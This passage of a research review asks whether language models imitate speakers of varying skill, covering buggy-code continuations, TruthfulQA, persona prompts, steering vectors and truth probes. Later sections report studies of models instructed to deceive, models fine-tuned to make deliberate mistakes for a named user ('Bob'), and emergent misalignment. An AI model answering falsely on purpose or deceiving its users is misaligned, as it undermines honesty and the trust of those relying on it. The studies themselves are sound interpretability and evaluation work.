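They also passed the finished programs to an automatic repair tool designed for small bugs of this kind. The table shows how often the two CodeGen models succeeded.

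| Beginning of the function | CodeGen 350M | CodeGen 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.0% | 54.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Buggy | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Correct, program then repaired | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Buggy, program then repaired | 22.5% | 23.6% |

The tool broke many correct programs, but after it had run, the bug at the start of a program made little or no difference. This suggests that the lines the models added were about as good after a bug as after correct code. The comparison is not exact, because the tool may have repaired some of the models' own mistakes. It also does not work for a second set of problems, which used real bugs from programming contests, because the tool seldom fixed those. A single changed operator may be too weak a cue to an author's skill, whereas Codex was given three whole buggy functions.

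### Mistakes that programmers really made

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested newer models on 16,899 bugs from open-source Java projects, each confined to a single statement that a programmer later fixed. They gave the models the code before the statement, sampled five continuations, and checked whether any exactly matched the buggy or the fixed version. The models were StarCoder2 in three sizes, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3. All have open weights and 3 to 15 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

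The researchers also estimated whether the models' main source of training code contained the bug, the fix or both. It contained neither in 67% of cases, only the fix in 14%, only the bug in 7% and both in 13%. The models reproduced the bug more often than the fix in all four groups, most strongly when the training code contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the training code helped very little.

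A perfect imitator might produce this result, because the collection includes only places where a programmer wrote a bug and leaves out all the places where programmers got the line right the first time. The result therefore doesn't show that the models write buggy code more often than correct code in general. Al-Kaswan and colleagues similarly note that these bugs are natural mistakes that were convincing enough to get past testing and perhaps review. Fixes also tend to be longer than bugs, which makes an exact match less likely. If a model gives every token a probability of 80%, it will reproduce a 10-token line 10.7% of the time and a 12-token line only 6.9% of the time.

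By one measure, the models seemed to favour the fix. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the probability of the least likely token in each version, and it was higher for the fix in 68–79% of pairs, depending on the model and the contents of its training code. They suggest that the models have in some sense learned that the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug.

The measure does not really support this, because a line's probability is the product of all its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a bug's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a fix's three tokens have 0.3 each. The fix has the higher minimum, but the model will write the bug three times as often. The geometric mean, which uses all the tokens and adjusts for length, is less reassuring. With StarCoder2-7B, the fix had the higher geometric mean in 62% of pairs when the training code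 contained only the fix, but in 44% when it contained only the bug.

This study did not vary any cue to the author, so it can't show whether the models would have written the fix for a better programmer. A model may also repeat a bug because it has memorised that line, without inferring anything about who wrote it. The three sizes of StarCoder2 behaved much alike, so size alone did little to reduce the preference for bugs.

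*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 studies and attributes some bugs to flaws in the human-written training code and others to limits of the models, such as weak reasoning about what a program means. These two causes correspond roughly to imitation and inability, but a count of bugs cannot show how many come from each.

Current coding models solve much harder problems than Codex could, and developers have trained them extensively to follow instructions. The size of the effect in Codex is therefore a poor guide to how much buggy examples would affect them. To repeat the experiment, researchers would need problems that these models sometimes fail to solve.

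### Falsehoods learned from people

TruthfulQA, the set of questions on which Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, was designed to test whether models repeat human misconceptions. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguish two reasons a model might give a false answer. The first is that it has not learned a task well enough. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to multiply 1241 by 123, for example, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. Better training on the same text should reduce such errors. The second is that the falsehood is common in the training text, so a model that predicts the text well will produce it. Lin and colleagues call falsehoods of this second kind imitative falsehoods.

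TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracy theories. GPT-3's answers included the claims that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that the US government caused the 9/11 attacks. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, gave true answers to 37.0% of the questions, and the largest, with 175 billion, to 20.4%.

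Despite this decline, answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% in the smallest model to 18.2% in the largest. True but uninformative answers fell from 22.8% to 2.2%. Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" and irrelevant remarks as true because they assert nothing false. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied that you smash a mirror, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The smallest model's answer avoided the superstition but is hardly a sign of knowledge. However, larger models also did worse when choosing among prepared answers, so vague replies cannot explain the whole decline.

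The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also made the decline look steeper. They tested their first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded questions that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. Across all the questions, average truthfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.33 in the smallest model to 0.21 in the largest. On the untested questions, it fell less, from 0.38 to 0.28. Larger models in the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used to select questions, were also less truthful than smaller ones.

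To test whether the form of the questions caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. Larger models did better on these control questions, and the largest did well. For example, GPT-3 said that people can turn into pillars of salt, as Lot's wife does in the Bible, but not into trees. The first question does not seem to require any ability that the second does not, so imitation is the better explanation.

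Other controls are less convincing. GPT-3 correctly said that chocolate chip cookies come from the United States but wrongly said that fortune cookies come from China. Because these are two separate facts, the model may have learned only one of them. Such controls therefore rule out trouble with the wording, but not ignorance of the truth. Lin and colleagues likewise say that weaknesses related to the questions' meaning are harder to rule out.

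Rewording the questions barely changed the scores. Under both wordings, GPT-3's answer was that a goldfish has a memory of three seconds. The answers were consistent but wrong, as one would expect if most authors who mention the subject share the misconception. A mixture of speakers leads to contradictions only when speakers who disagree each have enough weight to determine some of the answers.

### One set of questions, six prompts

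Lin and colleagues also gave the largest GPT-3 model the same questions under six different prompts. The usual one contained ordinary trivia questions with correct answers. Another contained three answers by a conspiracy theorist who recommends crystals and psychic mediums for feeling better. Three others presented the question in a blog post, in an online chat, and on its own. The last attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who was instructed to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

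| Prompt | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary trivia | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Question alone | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Online chat | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 21.4% |

The program always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not cause these differences. Some of the answers contradict each other, even though only the text before the question changed. With the conspiracy theorist's prompt, GPT-3's answer was that the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, diabetes and autism, among other conditions. With the Professor Smith prompt, its answer was that aspartame is not known to cause any health problems.

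The first column overstates how effective the professor is as a cue. True answers rose by 37.7 percentage points compared with ordinary trivia, but 34.5 of those points came from uninformative ones, which the professor's instructions had encouraged. Informative true answers rose by only 3.2 points, little more than chance could produce with 817 questions. The professor's prompt mostly stopped GPT-3 from stating falsehoods and seldom led it to state the truth instead. It also combines a speaker with explicit instructions, so the scores cannot show which mattered.

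The conspiracy theorist's prompt is better evidence for a mixture of speakers. It gave no instructions, yet it cut the share of answers that were both true and informative from 18.2% to 10.9%, far more than chance would explain. So on at least 7.3% of the questions, GPT-3 gave a true and informative answer after ordinary trivia but not after the conspiracy theorist's answers. GPT-3 was able to answer those questions, so lack of ability cannot explain why it failed to after the conspiracy theorist's prompt.

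Even under the best prompt, however, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to only 24.0% of the questions. The share it could answer under at least one prompt may be higher, because different prompts may have worked on different questions. For the rest, GPT-3 may have lacked the information, or none of the six prompts may have suggested a speaker who would give the true answer. Some answers changed with the speaker but were still wrong. As the professor, GPT-3 answered that the drug LSD can stay in spinal fluid for up to two weeks, and after the conspiracy theorist's answers it gave a version of the same myth with a limit of one year.

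### When larger models did worse, and later better

Imitative falsehoods should become more common as models get better at predicting text, at least when the prompt contains no cue that the author is well informed. McKenzie and colleagues call this cause of declining performance unwanted imitation. They ran a contest with cash prizes for tasks on which larger models did worse, and received 99 entries. They attributed the decline to unwanted imitation in only one of the 11 winning tasks.

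That task tested whether models could recognize a valid inference. For example, if John has a pet, then he has a dog, and he does not have a dog, so he has no pet. People often get such inferences wrong, so the training text probably contains many examples of the mistake. In most model families, small models were right nearly every time and large ones almost never. Imitation could explain this, but the correct answer to every question was Yes, so a growing tendency to answer No would produce the same scores without any imitation. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, got almost all of the questions right.

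Performance can also decline with model size because an ability is only partly developed. One winning task inserted the word "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. Small models guessed, while many larger ones could answer the original question but overlooked the "not", so they scored below chance. McKenzie and colleagues expect performance on such tasks to recover once a model can do what the question asks. They find unwanted imitation harder to predict, because a larger model might learn when to set aside what its training text usually says, or it might follow that text more closely.

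Later models did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues report that the improvements came from training on human preferences, access to a web browser and more careful selection of training text. On the multiple-choice version, scores slowly began to improve with size among the largest models in three newer families. Anthropic had trained one of these families to behave as if a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without that training, Anthropic's models became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had.

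The extra training was meant to build in the effect of a prompt, not to teach new facts, so this comparison suggests that the larger models already had some of the correct answers but had to be steered towards imitating a speaker who would give them. Scores from more recent models are harder to interpret, because the questions and their answers have been public since 2021 and may be in the training text. A model could also do well with a neutral prompt and still repeat the old myths when the prompt contains a few answers by a conspiracy theorist. Researchers would have to test newer models with both prompts to find out.

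## Asking chat models to answer as experts, novices and children

The conspiracy theorist's answers changed what GPT-3 wrote without instructing it to do anything. People who use chat models usually tell the model directly to answer as, say, a mathematics professor or a ten-year-old. Like the earlier cues, such a role leaves the question unchanged. But it is also an instruction, and developers train chat models both to follow instructions and to answer correctly. These two goals conflict when a user asks the model to play someone who makes mistakes.

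### Expert roles and irrelevant ones

If a chat model normally answers as a speaker of moderate skill, an expert role should make it more accurate. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) reported that models told to be experts in a question's subject did better than models told to be experts in something else. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) points out that this experiment did not test models without a role for comparison. The difference may have come entirely from the wrong role lowering accuracy.

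Luz de Araujo and colleagues proposed three criteria. An expert role should do at least as well as no role, an irrelevant detail such as a name should make no difference, and a relevant attribute such as education should change accuracy in the expected direction. They tested nine chat models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. They set the temperature to zero so that random sampling did not affect the results.

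Expert roles mostly helped a little or made no difference. Accuracy rose or didn't change significantly on 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B improved significantly on 37% of tasks and got worse on none when it answered as an expert in a fairly narrow field. But Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many in the role of a very narrow specialist.

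Some of the gains may have come from hints in the roles. Another model wrote the narrower roles separately for each question, so a question about rounding might come with the role of an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which names the topic and perhaps the method. On average, these narrow, tailored roles raised accuracy significantly, but broad roles and handwritten ones did not. A prompt that stated the topic without mentioning a speaker would show how much of the gain came from the hint.

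Telling a model an irrelevant detail, such as its name or favourite colour, significantly changed its performance on 14–59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and in one case by almost 30 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the effect because they use the worst result from 12 names or six colours. Even if all 12 names were equally good, the worst would score about 1.6 standard errors below the average by chance. But names and colours also significantly lowered accuracy on average, which picking the worst case cannot explain. Larger models were not significantly more robust. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters.

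A change of speaker is a poor explanation for these losses, and distraction is a simpler one. One could argue that people who state their favourite colour before a mathematics problem tend to be children, but that argument is hard to extend to a dozen ordinary first names.

Relevant attributes changed accuracy in the expected direction, but only slightly. Each step up a six-level scale from no education to a graduate degree raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.5 points in total. Among real people the gap would be far larger, since many of the questions were at university level. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) found a similarly small effect after changing only the words that described the role. A student described negatively did worse than people described positively, but the average difference in the probability of the correct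 answer was 0.0027.

Expert roles can also make a model less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. In a separate test of written answers, Mistral 7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice. When told to be a mathematics expert, it contradicted that answer by claiming that nine of the 36 outcomes total less than 3, when only one does.

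Hu and colleagues suggest that a role pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They also compared expert roles with roles chosen at random. In Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model, most expert roles lowered the overall score for written answers, yet the expert whose subject matched the question generally did better than a random role. A role can therefore have two effects at once, which a comparison with an irrelevant role of the same length would separate. If $A$ is accuracy, then

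$$A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{irrelevant}}) + (A_{\text{irrelevant}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

Suppose accuracy is 72% with no role, 65% with an irrelevant role and 68% with an expert role. Accuracy is 4 points lower with the expert role than with no role because having a role at all lowers it by 7 points and choosing an expert as the speaker raises it by 3.

The balance also depends on training. Hu and colleagues tested two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Every role improved their scores on reasoning, coding and science, whatever the role's subject. The researchers attribute this to the longer prompt, which seems to trigger the kind of reasoning the models were trained on. In an experiment that compared only an expert role with no role, the improvement would have looked like an effect of expertise.

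### Playing a weaker pupil

Weak roles are a sharper test, because the model can clearly do better than the role requires. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared six models with 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6 on a Norwegian reading test, which asked questions about short texts. The researchers told the models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always be correct.

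The pupils used for comparison answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 97.4% correctly, and the other five models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Giving the instructions in Norwegian did not help.

GPT-5.4's mistakes were mostly different from the children's. The correlation between how often it missed each question and how often pupils did was 0.26, compared with 0.90 between two separate groups of pupils and 0.41 between random guessing and pupils. Random guessing probably scored higher because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for both guessers and children. GPT-5.4 made so few errors that its correlation was unlikely to be high, but the result shows no sign of a child's pattern of mistakes. Balog and Bakken also asked two of the models to play a below-average pupil, and one of them largely ignored the request.

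They had more success when they took information away. They had each model list at most four facts from a text, then removed the text and made the model answer from its list. The gap between Llama 3.3 70B's average score and the pupils' shrank from 27.9 percentage points to 3.7. Discarding facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose which to keep. This method limits what the model is able to answer, rather than asking it to imitate a weaker speaker, but the correlation with the pupils' mistakes still reached only 0.30.

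Older and smaller models respond less uniformly. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 questions from a national test of American pupils. They placed the models and the pupils on one scale with the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a test-taker's ability $\theta$ and a question's difficulty $b$:

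$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}$$

They then expressed each model's ability as a percentile among pupils in the relevant grade. A model that perfectly imitated the average pupil would be at the 50th percentile.

| Model | Grade 4 reading, no role | Grade 4 reading, as a fourth-grader | Grade 8 mathematics, no role | Grade 8 mathematics, as an eighth-grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
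| o3-mini | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7 | 77.9 | 85.2 | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.7 | 61.8 | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.2 | 5.2 | 99.3 | 22.5 |

Qwen2.5 7B could answer most of these questions and gave wrong answers when told to be a child, so inability did not cause its mistakes. But it imitated the average fourth-grader poorly, scoring close to what random guessing would have produced. The prompt that changed scores most told the model to judge whether an average pupil would get the question right and, if not, to pick the pupil's most likely mistake. A model can follow that prompt by working out the correct answer and avoiding it. The American data record how many pupils chose each wrong option, so researchers could check whether the model's wrong answers are the ones pupils chose most often. If they were, that would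 be much better evidence that it was imitating pupils.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulates pupils at four skill levels. It acknowledges that the model's own ability still limits how skilled a pupil it can play.

Simulated pupils can also slip out of character in conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated children. Each child had a written profile of its knowledge, reasoning and misconceptions. When the models departed from these profiles, they usually made the child know too much, which Xu and colleagues call competence leakage. In a subtraction exercise, 66.9% of the departures involved knowledge or methods the child should not have had. These figures don't measure how often models slip, because the researchers chose only conversations with at least one departure.

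The researchers then tested whether the slips would recur. GPT-5.3 broke the profile again in 61.7% of cases when it saw only the teacher's last question from the subtraction exercise, and in 88.3% when it also saw the original conversation. Some of that increase is expected, because they had picked cases where the same model had slipped in the original conversation. When the model wrote new versions of the child's earlier replies, it slipped in 70.0% of cases.

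More capable models generally slipped less in this study, whereas in Balog and Bakken's they looked even less like children. The prompts may explain the difference. A profile that lists a misconception specifies which mistake to make, and a better model should follow it more closely. With "a typical fifth-grader", the model has to work out which questions such a child would miss. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help with the profiles. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 slipped slightly less on single questions but more in conversations.

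### Whether a poor impression counts against the mixture

A model that has learned to write as many kinds of people should have learned to write as a fifth-grader, but GPT-5.4's near-perfect score seems to suggest that it has not. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that capable models cannot "unknow" what they have learned, so expert knowledge still shapes their answers when they play a novice. This cannot be true of neural networks in general, because the chess model Maia-2 uses the same weights to play a weak player's blunders and a strong player's best moves. Maia-2 was, however, trained with the players' ratings attached to every position.

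A chat model asked to answer as a child may fail to do so because of the request itself. In ordinary text, a request to act like a fifth-grader usually comes before an adult's performance, whereas a worksheet with childish spelling comes before a child's answers, so only the worksheet is evidence that a child is writing. On the view that post-training selects one character, the Assistant, a chat model told to be a child gives the Assistant's impression of one, and the Assistant usually gets reading questions right.

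Kang and colleagues compared base models with chat models made from them, and their results partly support this. In one planning task, a person or a model played a traveller with a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the assistant opened by asking how the traveller was, the human and the base model said they were fine, while the chat model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Chat models mentioned an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, depending on the model, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. However, only the chat models had an explicit instruction to simulate a user, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

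Post-training is probably not the only reason models struggle to imitate weak speakers. Kang and colleagues say that base models also struggle to set knowledge aside, and that they reproduce many of people's typical false beliefs and faulty methods, but usually less often than people do. They give no figures for this. Even if they are right, the mixture explanation could still hold. People seldom publish their wrong answers to reading tests, so the training text may contain few weak speakers to imitate. A model may also be unable to predict which questions a child would miss, which would be a different kind of lack of ability.

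Post-training can strengthen or weaken a persona's effect on a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues measured how much 57 personal attributes shifted the answers of seven base models and their post-trained versions. Depending on the model, the average shift after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as before. The effects did not grow uniformly, as they might have if post-training had only sharpened the models' probabilities. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task.

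These questions concerned opinions, decisions and social judgements, not facts. A model can imitate a cautious person's choices without losing any skill. Similarly, when *In-Context Impersonation* told models to be people of different ages, the way they explored a simple two-option game changed with age in a human-like way. Post-training may keep a model's competence close to the Assistant's while letting its tastes and habits vary.

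Researchers could test this by giving a base model and its chat version the same reading questions after each of three prompts: an instruction to be a child, a child's answers about other texts, and an adult's answers about those texts. If the base model made children's mistakes only after the child's answers, and the chat model made them after neither child prompt, post-training would probably be the reason for the near-perfect scores. If the base model also answered correctly after the child's answers, that would be evidence against the mixture explanation, at least for this skill.

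### Statements, names and conversation histories

The form of a cue matters even when it conveys the same fact. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) told seven chat models about a user's age, gender or ethnicity in several ways. Some prompts stated the attribute, some gave a name typical of the group, and some included earlier conversations from such a person. Statements and names appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation.

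The researchers made 24 comparisons for each form of cue, one for every combination of eight tasks and three attributes. A statement in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of them, while a name in the system prompt did so in only one. Conversations written by real people produced differences in nine. Another form of cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

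Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat an explicit statement of a user's attribute as a request for a tailored answer. If so, tests that use such statements overestimate how much a model adapts to people in ordinary use. A null result with a name may mean only that the model didn't connect the name with the attribute. Conversation histories are the most natural cue, but their topics also varied, which may explain some of the differences.

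All these cues describe the user, not whoever is answering. Different answers to different users need not contradict each other, since medical advice, for example, may reasonably depend on age. The cleanest task was judging whether a medical claim was true, because the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Accuracy fell when the user's message stated an attribute or gave a name. When models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, every form of cue made them agree less often with Reddit users' verdict, by up to seven percentage points. This again looks more like distraction than like the model answering as a different speaker for each group.

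A genuine speaker should also reappear from question to question. Zhou and colleagues tested for a related kind of regularity. They measured how post-training changed each attribute's effect on 181 questions, then checked whether those changes predicted the changes on 45 new questions. In six of the seven pairs of models, separate estimates for each attribute and task predicted better than one overall multiplier. The gains were modest, and only two were significant under the strictest test. The patterns also transferred poorly between models. In 40 of 42 cases, a pattern taken from one model and rescaled to fit another predicted worse than a single multiplier. An experiment on one chat model is therefore a weak guide to how personas affect another.

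### Steering without a prompt

Researchers can change a model's activations directly instead of giving it an instruction. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, made vectors for seven traits, such as humour and a tendency to make things up, by taking a model's average activations when it showed the trait and subtracting the average when it showed the opposite. They added these vectors while models answered school questions, and GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 0 to 1. Steering towards a trait changed the average score by 0.172 in Qwen3-4B but by only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B.

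This result does not establish that larger models hold more firmly to one speaker, though they may. Wu and Henriksson multiplied every vector by the same number without adjusting for its length, so the push may have been weaker relative to the larger model's activations. A fairer test would adjust the strength until both models showed the trait equally clearly, then compare the quality of their answers. Even that test would provide little evidence about speakers of different skill, because the traits concern character more than expertise.

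In Qwen3-4B, steering towards the opposite of each trait also lowered the scores, and steering towards being factual or serious did some of the most harm. If the vectors had only selected a different speaker, a more factual speaker should have scored no worse. Wu and Henriksson conclude that the vectors often act as disturbances. By contrast, Karvonen's chess vector improved the model's play when added and worsened it when subtracted.

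However, disturbance explains only part of the effect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared real trait vectors in OLMo-3 with random vectors of the same strength and with vectors made from training examples with shuffled labels. The real vector for sycophancy raised the model's sycophancy score by up to 42.5 points, while the controls lowered it in eight of ten tests. The real vector therefore carried information about the trait that the controls lacked. A steered model may take on a character and also answer worse simply because its activations have been disturbed.

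## Whether the correct answer survives inside a model that states a false one

A model that answers a question correctly after one prompt and wrongly after another was able to answer it, but its outputs don't show what happened inside it when it answered wrongly. It may have worked out the correct answer and written something else, or the prompt may have stopped it from recalling the answer. Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by examining the model's activations. If the activations still encode the truth when the model states a falsehood as one speaker, missing knowledge did not cause the falsehood. As with other ways of recovering an answer, failing to find the truth proves less, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

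In chess, the probes on Maia-2 usually detected an attack on a piece that the network was about to lose. For statements in ordinary language, researchers train truth probes to tell true statements from false ones.

### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements already known to be true or false and runs each one through the model. The researcher records the activations at one layer, usually at the statement's last token, as a list $h$ of several thousand numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true:

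$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that these probabilities match the labels as well as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the probe's score.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe almost always scores the false statement higher.

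A probe's high AUROC on the speaker it was trained on is little evidence that it detects truth. If that speaker always answers correctly, the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so the probe may have learned to detect either. Researchers can find out which by testing the probe on a second speaker who makes known mistakes. A probe that detects truth will still score the correct answers higher, while one that predicts the model's output will score the mistakes higher.

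Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained separate probes for honest, neutral and deceptive instructions to predict whether the model would answer True or False. The probes did well under all three. The researchers infer that the model still represents the facts when told to deceive, but a probe can predict an incorrect answer without detecting the truth.

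The model's answers are better evidence here than the probes. Llama 3.1 8B judged 97.3% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral instruction and 10.3% under the deceptive one. Random guessing would have got about half of them right, so scoring as low as 10.3% required information about which statements were true. When two claims were joined by "or", the model scored 53.1% under the neutral instruction and 53.7% under the deceptive one. Both scores are close to chance, as one would expect if the model lacked the ability to judge those statements.

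### Alice, Bob and questions of different difficulty

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob, so they knew how each speaker should answer. They made 12 sets of yes/no-style questions, each with its own mistake and measure of difficulty.

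| Question | What makes it harder | Bob's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Larger numbers | Accepts the sum if its first digit is one too high |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Smaller cities | Says yes if it is in the Eastern Hemisphere |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Smaller cities | Says yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Did this author write this book? | Fewer reader ratings | Says yes if the first name is right |

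The researchers fine-tuned eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models. They labeled the easiest quarter of each set "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard".

To measure how much of the truth a probe recovered, they compared its AUROC with a floor and a ceiling. The floor came from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, both scored against the truth:

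$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

When probes were trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. It compared the model's activations after each of the two possible answers. In a harder test, probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested only on Bob's hard ones, so both the speaker and the difficulty changed. The best method then reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is 75% of the gap when calculated before rounding.

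Most of the missing quarter was still present in the activations. A probe trained on Bob's prompts, with the correct answers as labels, recovered 98% of the gap on new hard questions. The truth was therefore almost as readable from Bob's prompts as from Alice's, but a probe trained on Alice's easy questions could not find all of it.

Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, which is consistent with the model first working out the correct answer and then replacing it with Bob's. The researchers chose each probe's layer without looking at Bob's prompts, so they could not have picked the layer that gave the result they wanted. Probes trained on Bob's answers also tended not to switch to the model's output when tested on Alice's prompts. The models may therefore have computed both speakers' answers, as the arithmetic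 model of Joshi and colleagues apparently did.

Some of these results also reflect a lack of ability. On hard questions about modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock), the ceiling was only 0.60, so the models had barely learned the answers even as Alice, and no probe could have recovered much. On the questions about capitals and authors, the floor and ceiling were nearly equal because the models had not properly learned Bob's mistakes, so those sets provide little evidence about whether the correct answer survives.

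The main weakness is that Mallen and colleagues installed the errors on purpose. The models had first learned from ordinary text, and the fine-tuning that followed was mostly light and did not require erasing what they had learned. When the researchers instead updated all the weights, the share recovered by the best method on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69% (in a comparison without the largest model). Using many prompt styles instead of one also lowered the share recovered for Mistral 7B, from 63% to 41% on average across methods, but only from 87% to 83% for the best method.

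Bob is also unusually easy to identify, because he has one name and makes one kind of mistake. Mallen and colleagues suggest that their method might extend to a model that writes insecure code when the preceding code is low-quality. A probe trained on code that people can check might detect flaws that the model represents internally in code they can't check. They did not test this, and real training text does not label careless programmers the way the name "Bob" labels this speaker.

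### Historical characters who believed false things

Characters from history are more natural speakers, because they already appear in a model's training data. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play ten named figures and five typical people of a period. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 false ones on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so a probe that detects only truth should give both low scores, whichever character the model is playing.

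They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements unrelated to the characters. They then induced the characters in several ways, including a detailed prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the character, and fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice. The most intensive method, Open Character Training, trained the model to prefer the character's answers to its own and then to describe itself as the character.

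When prompted to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character every time, but the truth scores read from its activations changed little. The prompt and the fine-tuning lowered the scores of both the falsehoods the character believed and those it did not, but lowered the believed ones by less. This happened for all 15 characters, so the role affected the activations, but it did not make the character's false beliefs score as true.

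For comparison, the researchers tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | Rise in probe score of false claims | Defended the claim when challenged | Used the claim in later reasoning |
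|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The challenge was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned Darwin first asserts that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, he says that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The model drops the false claim but stays in character. When a claim was true and the character believed it, the fine-tuned models defended it 65% of the time, so they did not simply give way to any challenge.

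The last row of the table is not directly comparable with the others. The rise of 0.28 is only for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the two percentages cover a wider range of claims. These claims had the largest rise of any kind, and neutral claims hardly changed. The researchers checked whether the amount of training explained the difference, and a character model trained with the same recipe on as many examples still changed less.

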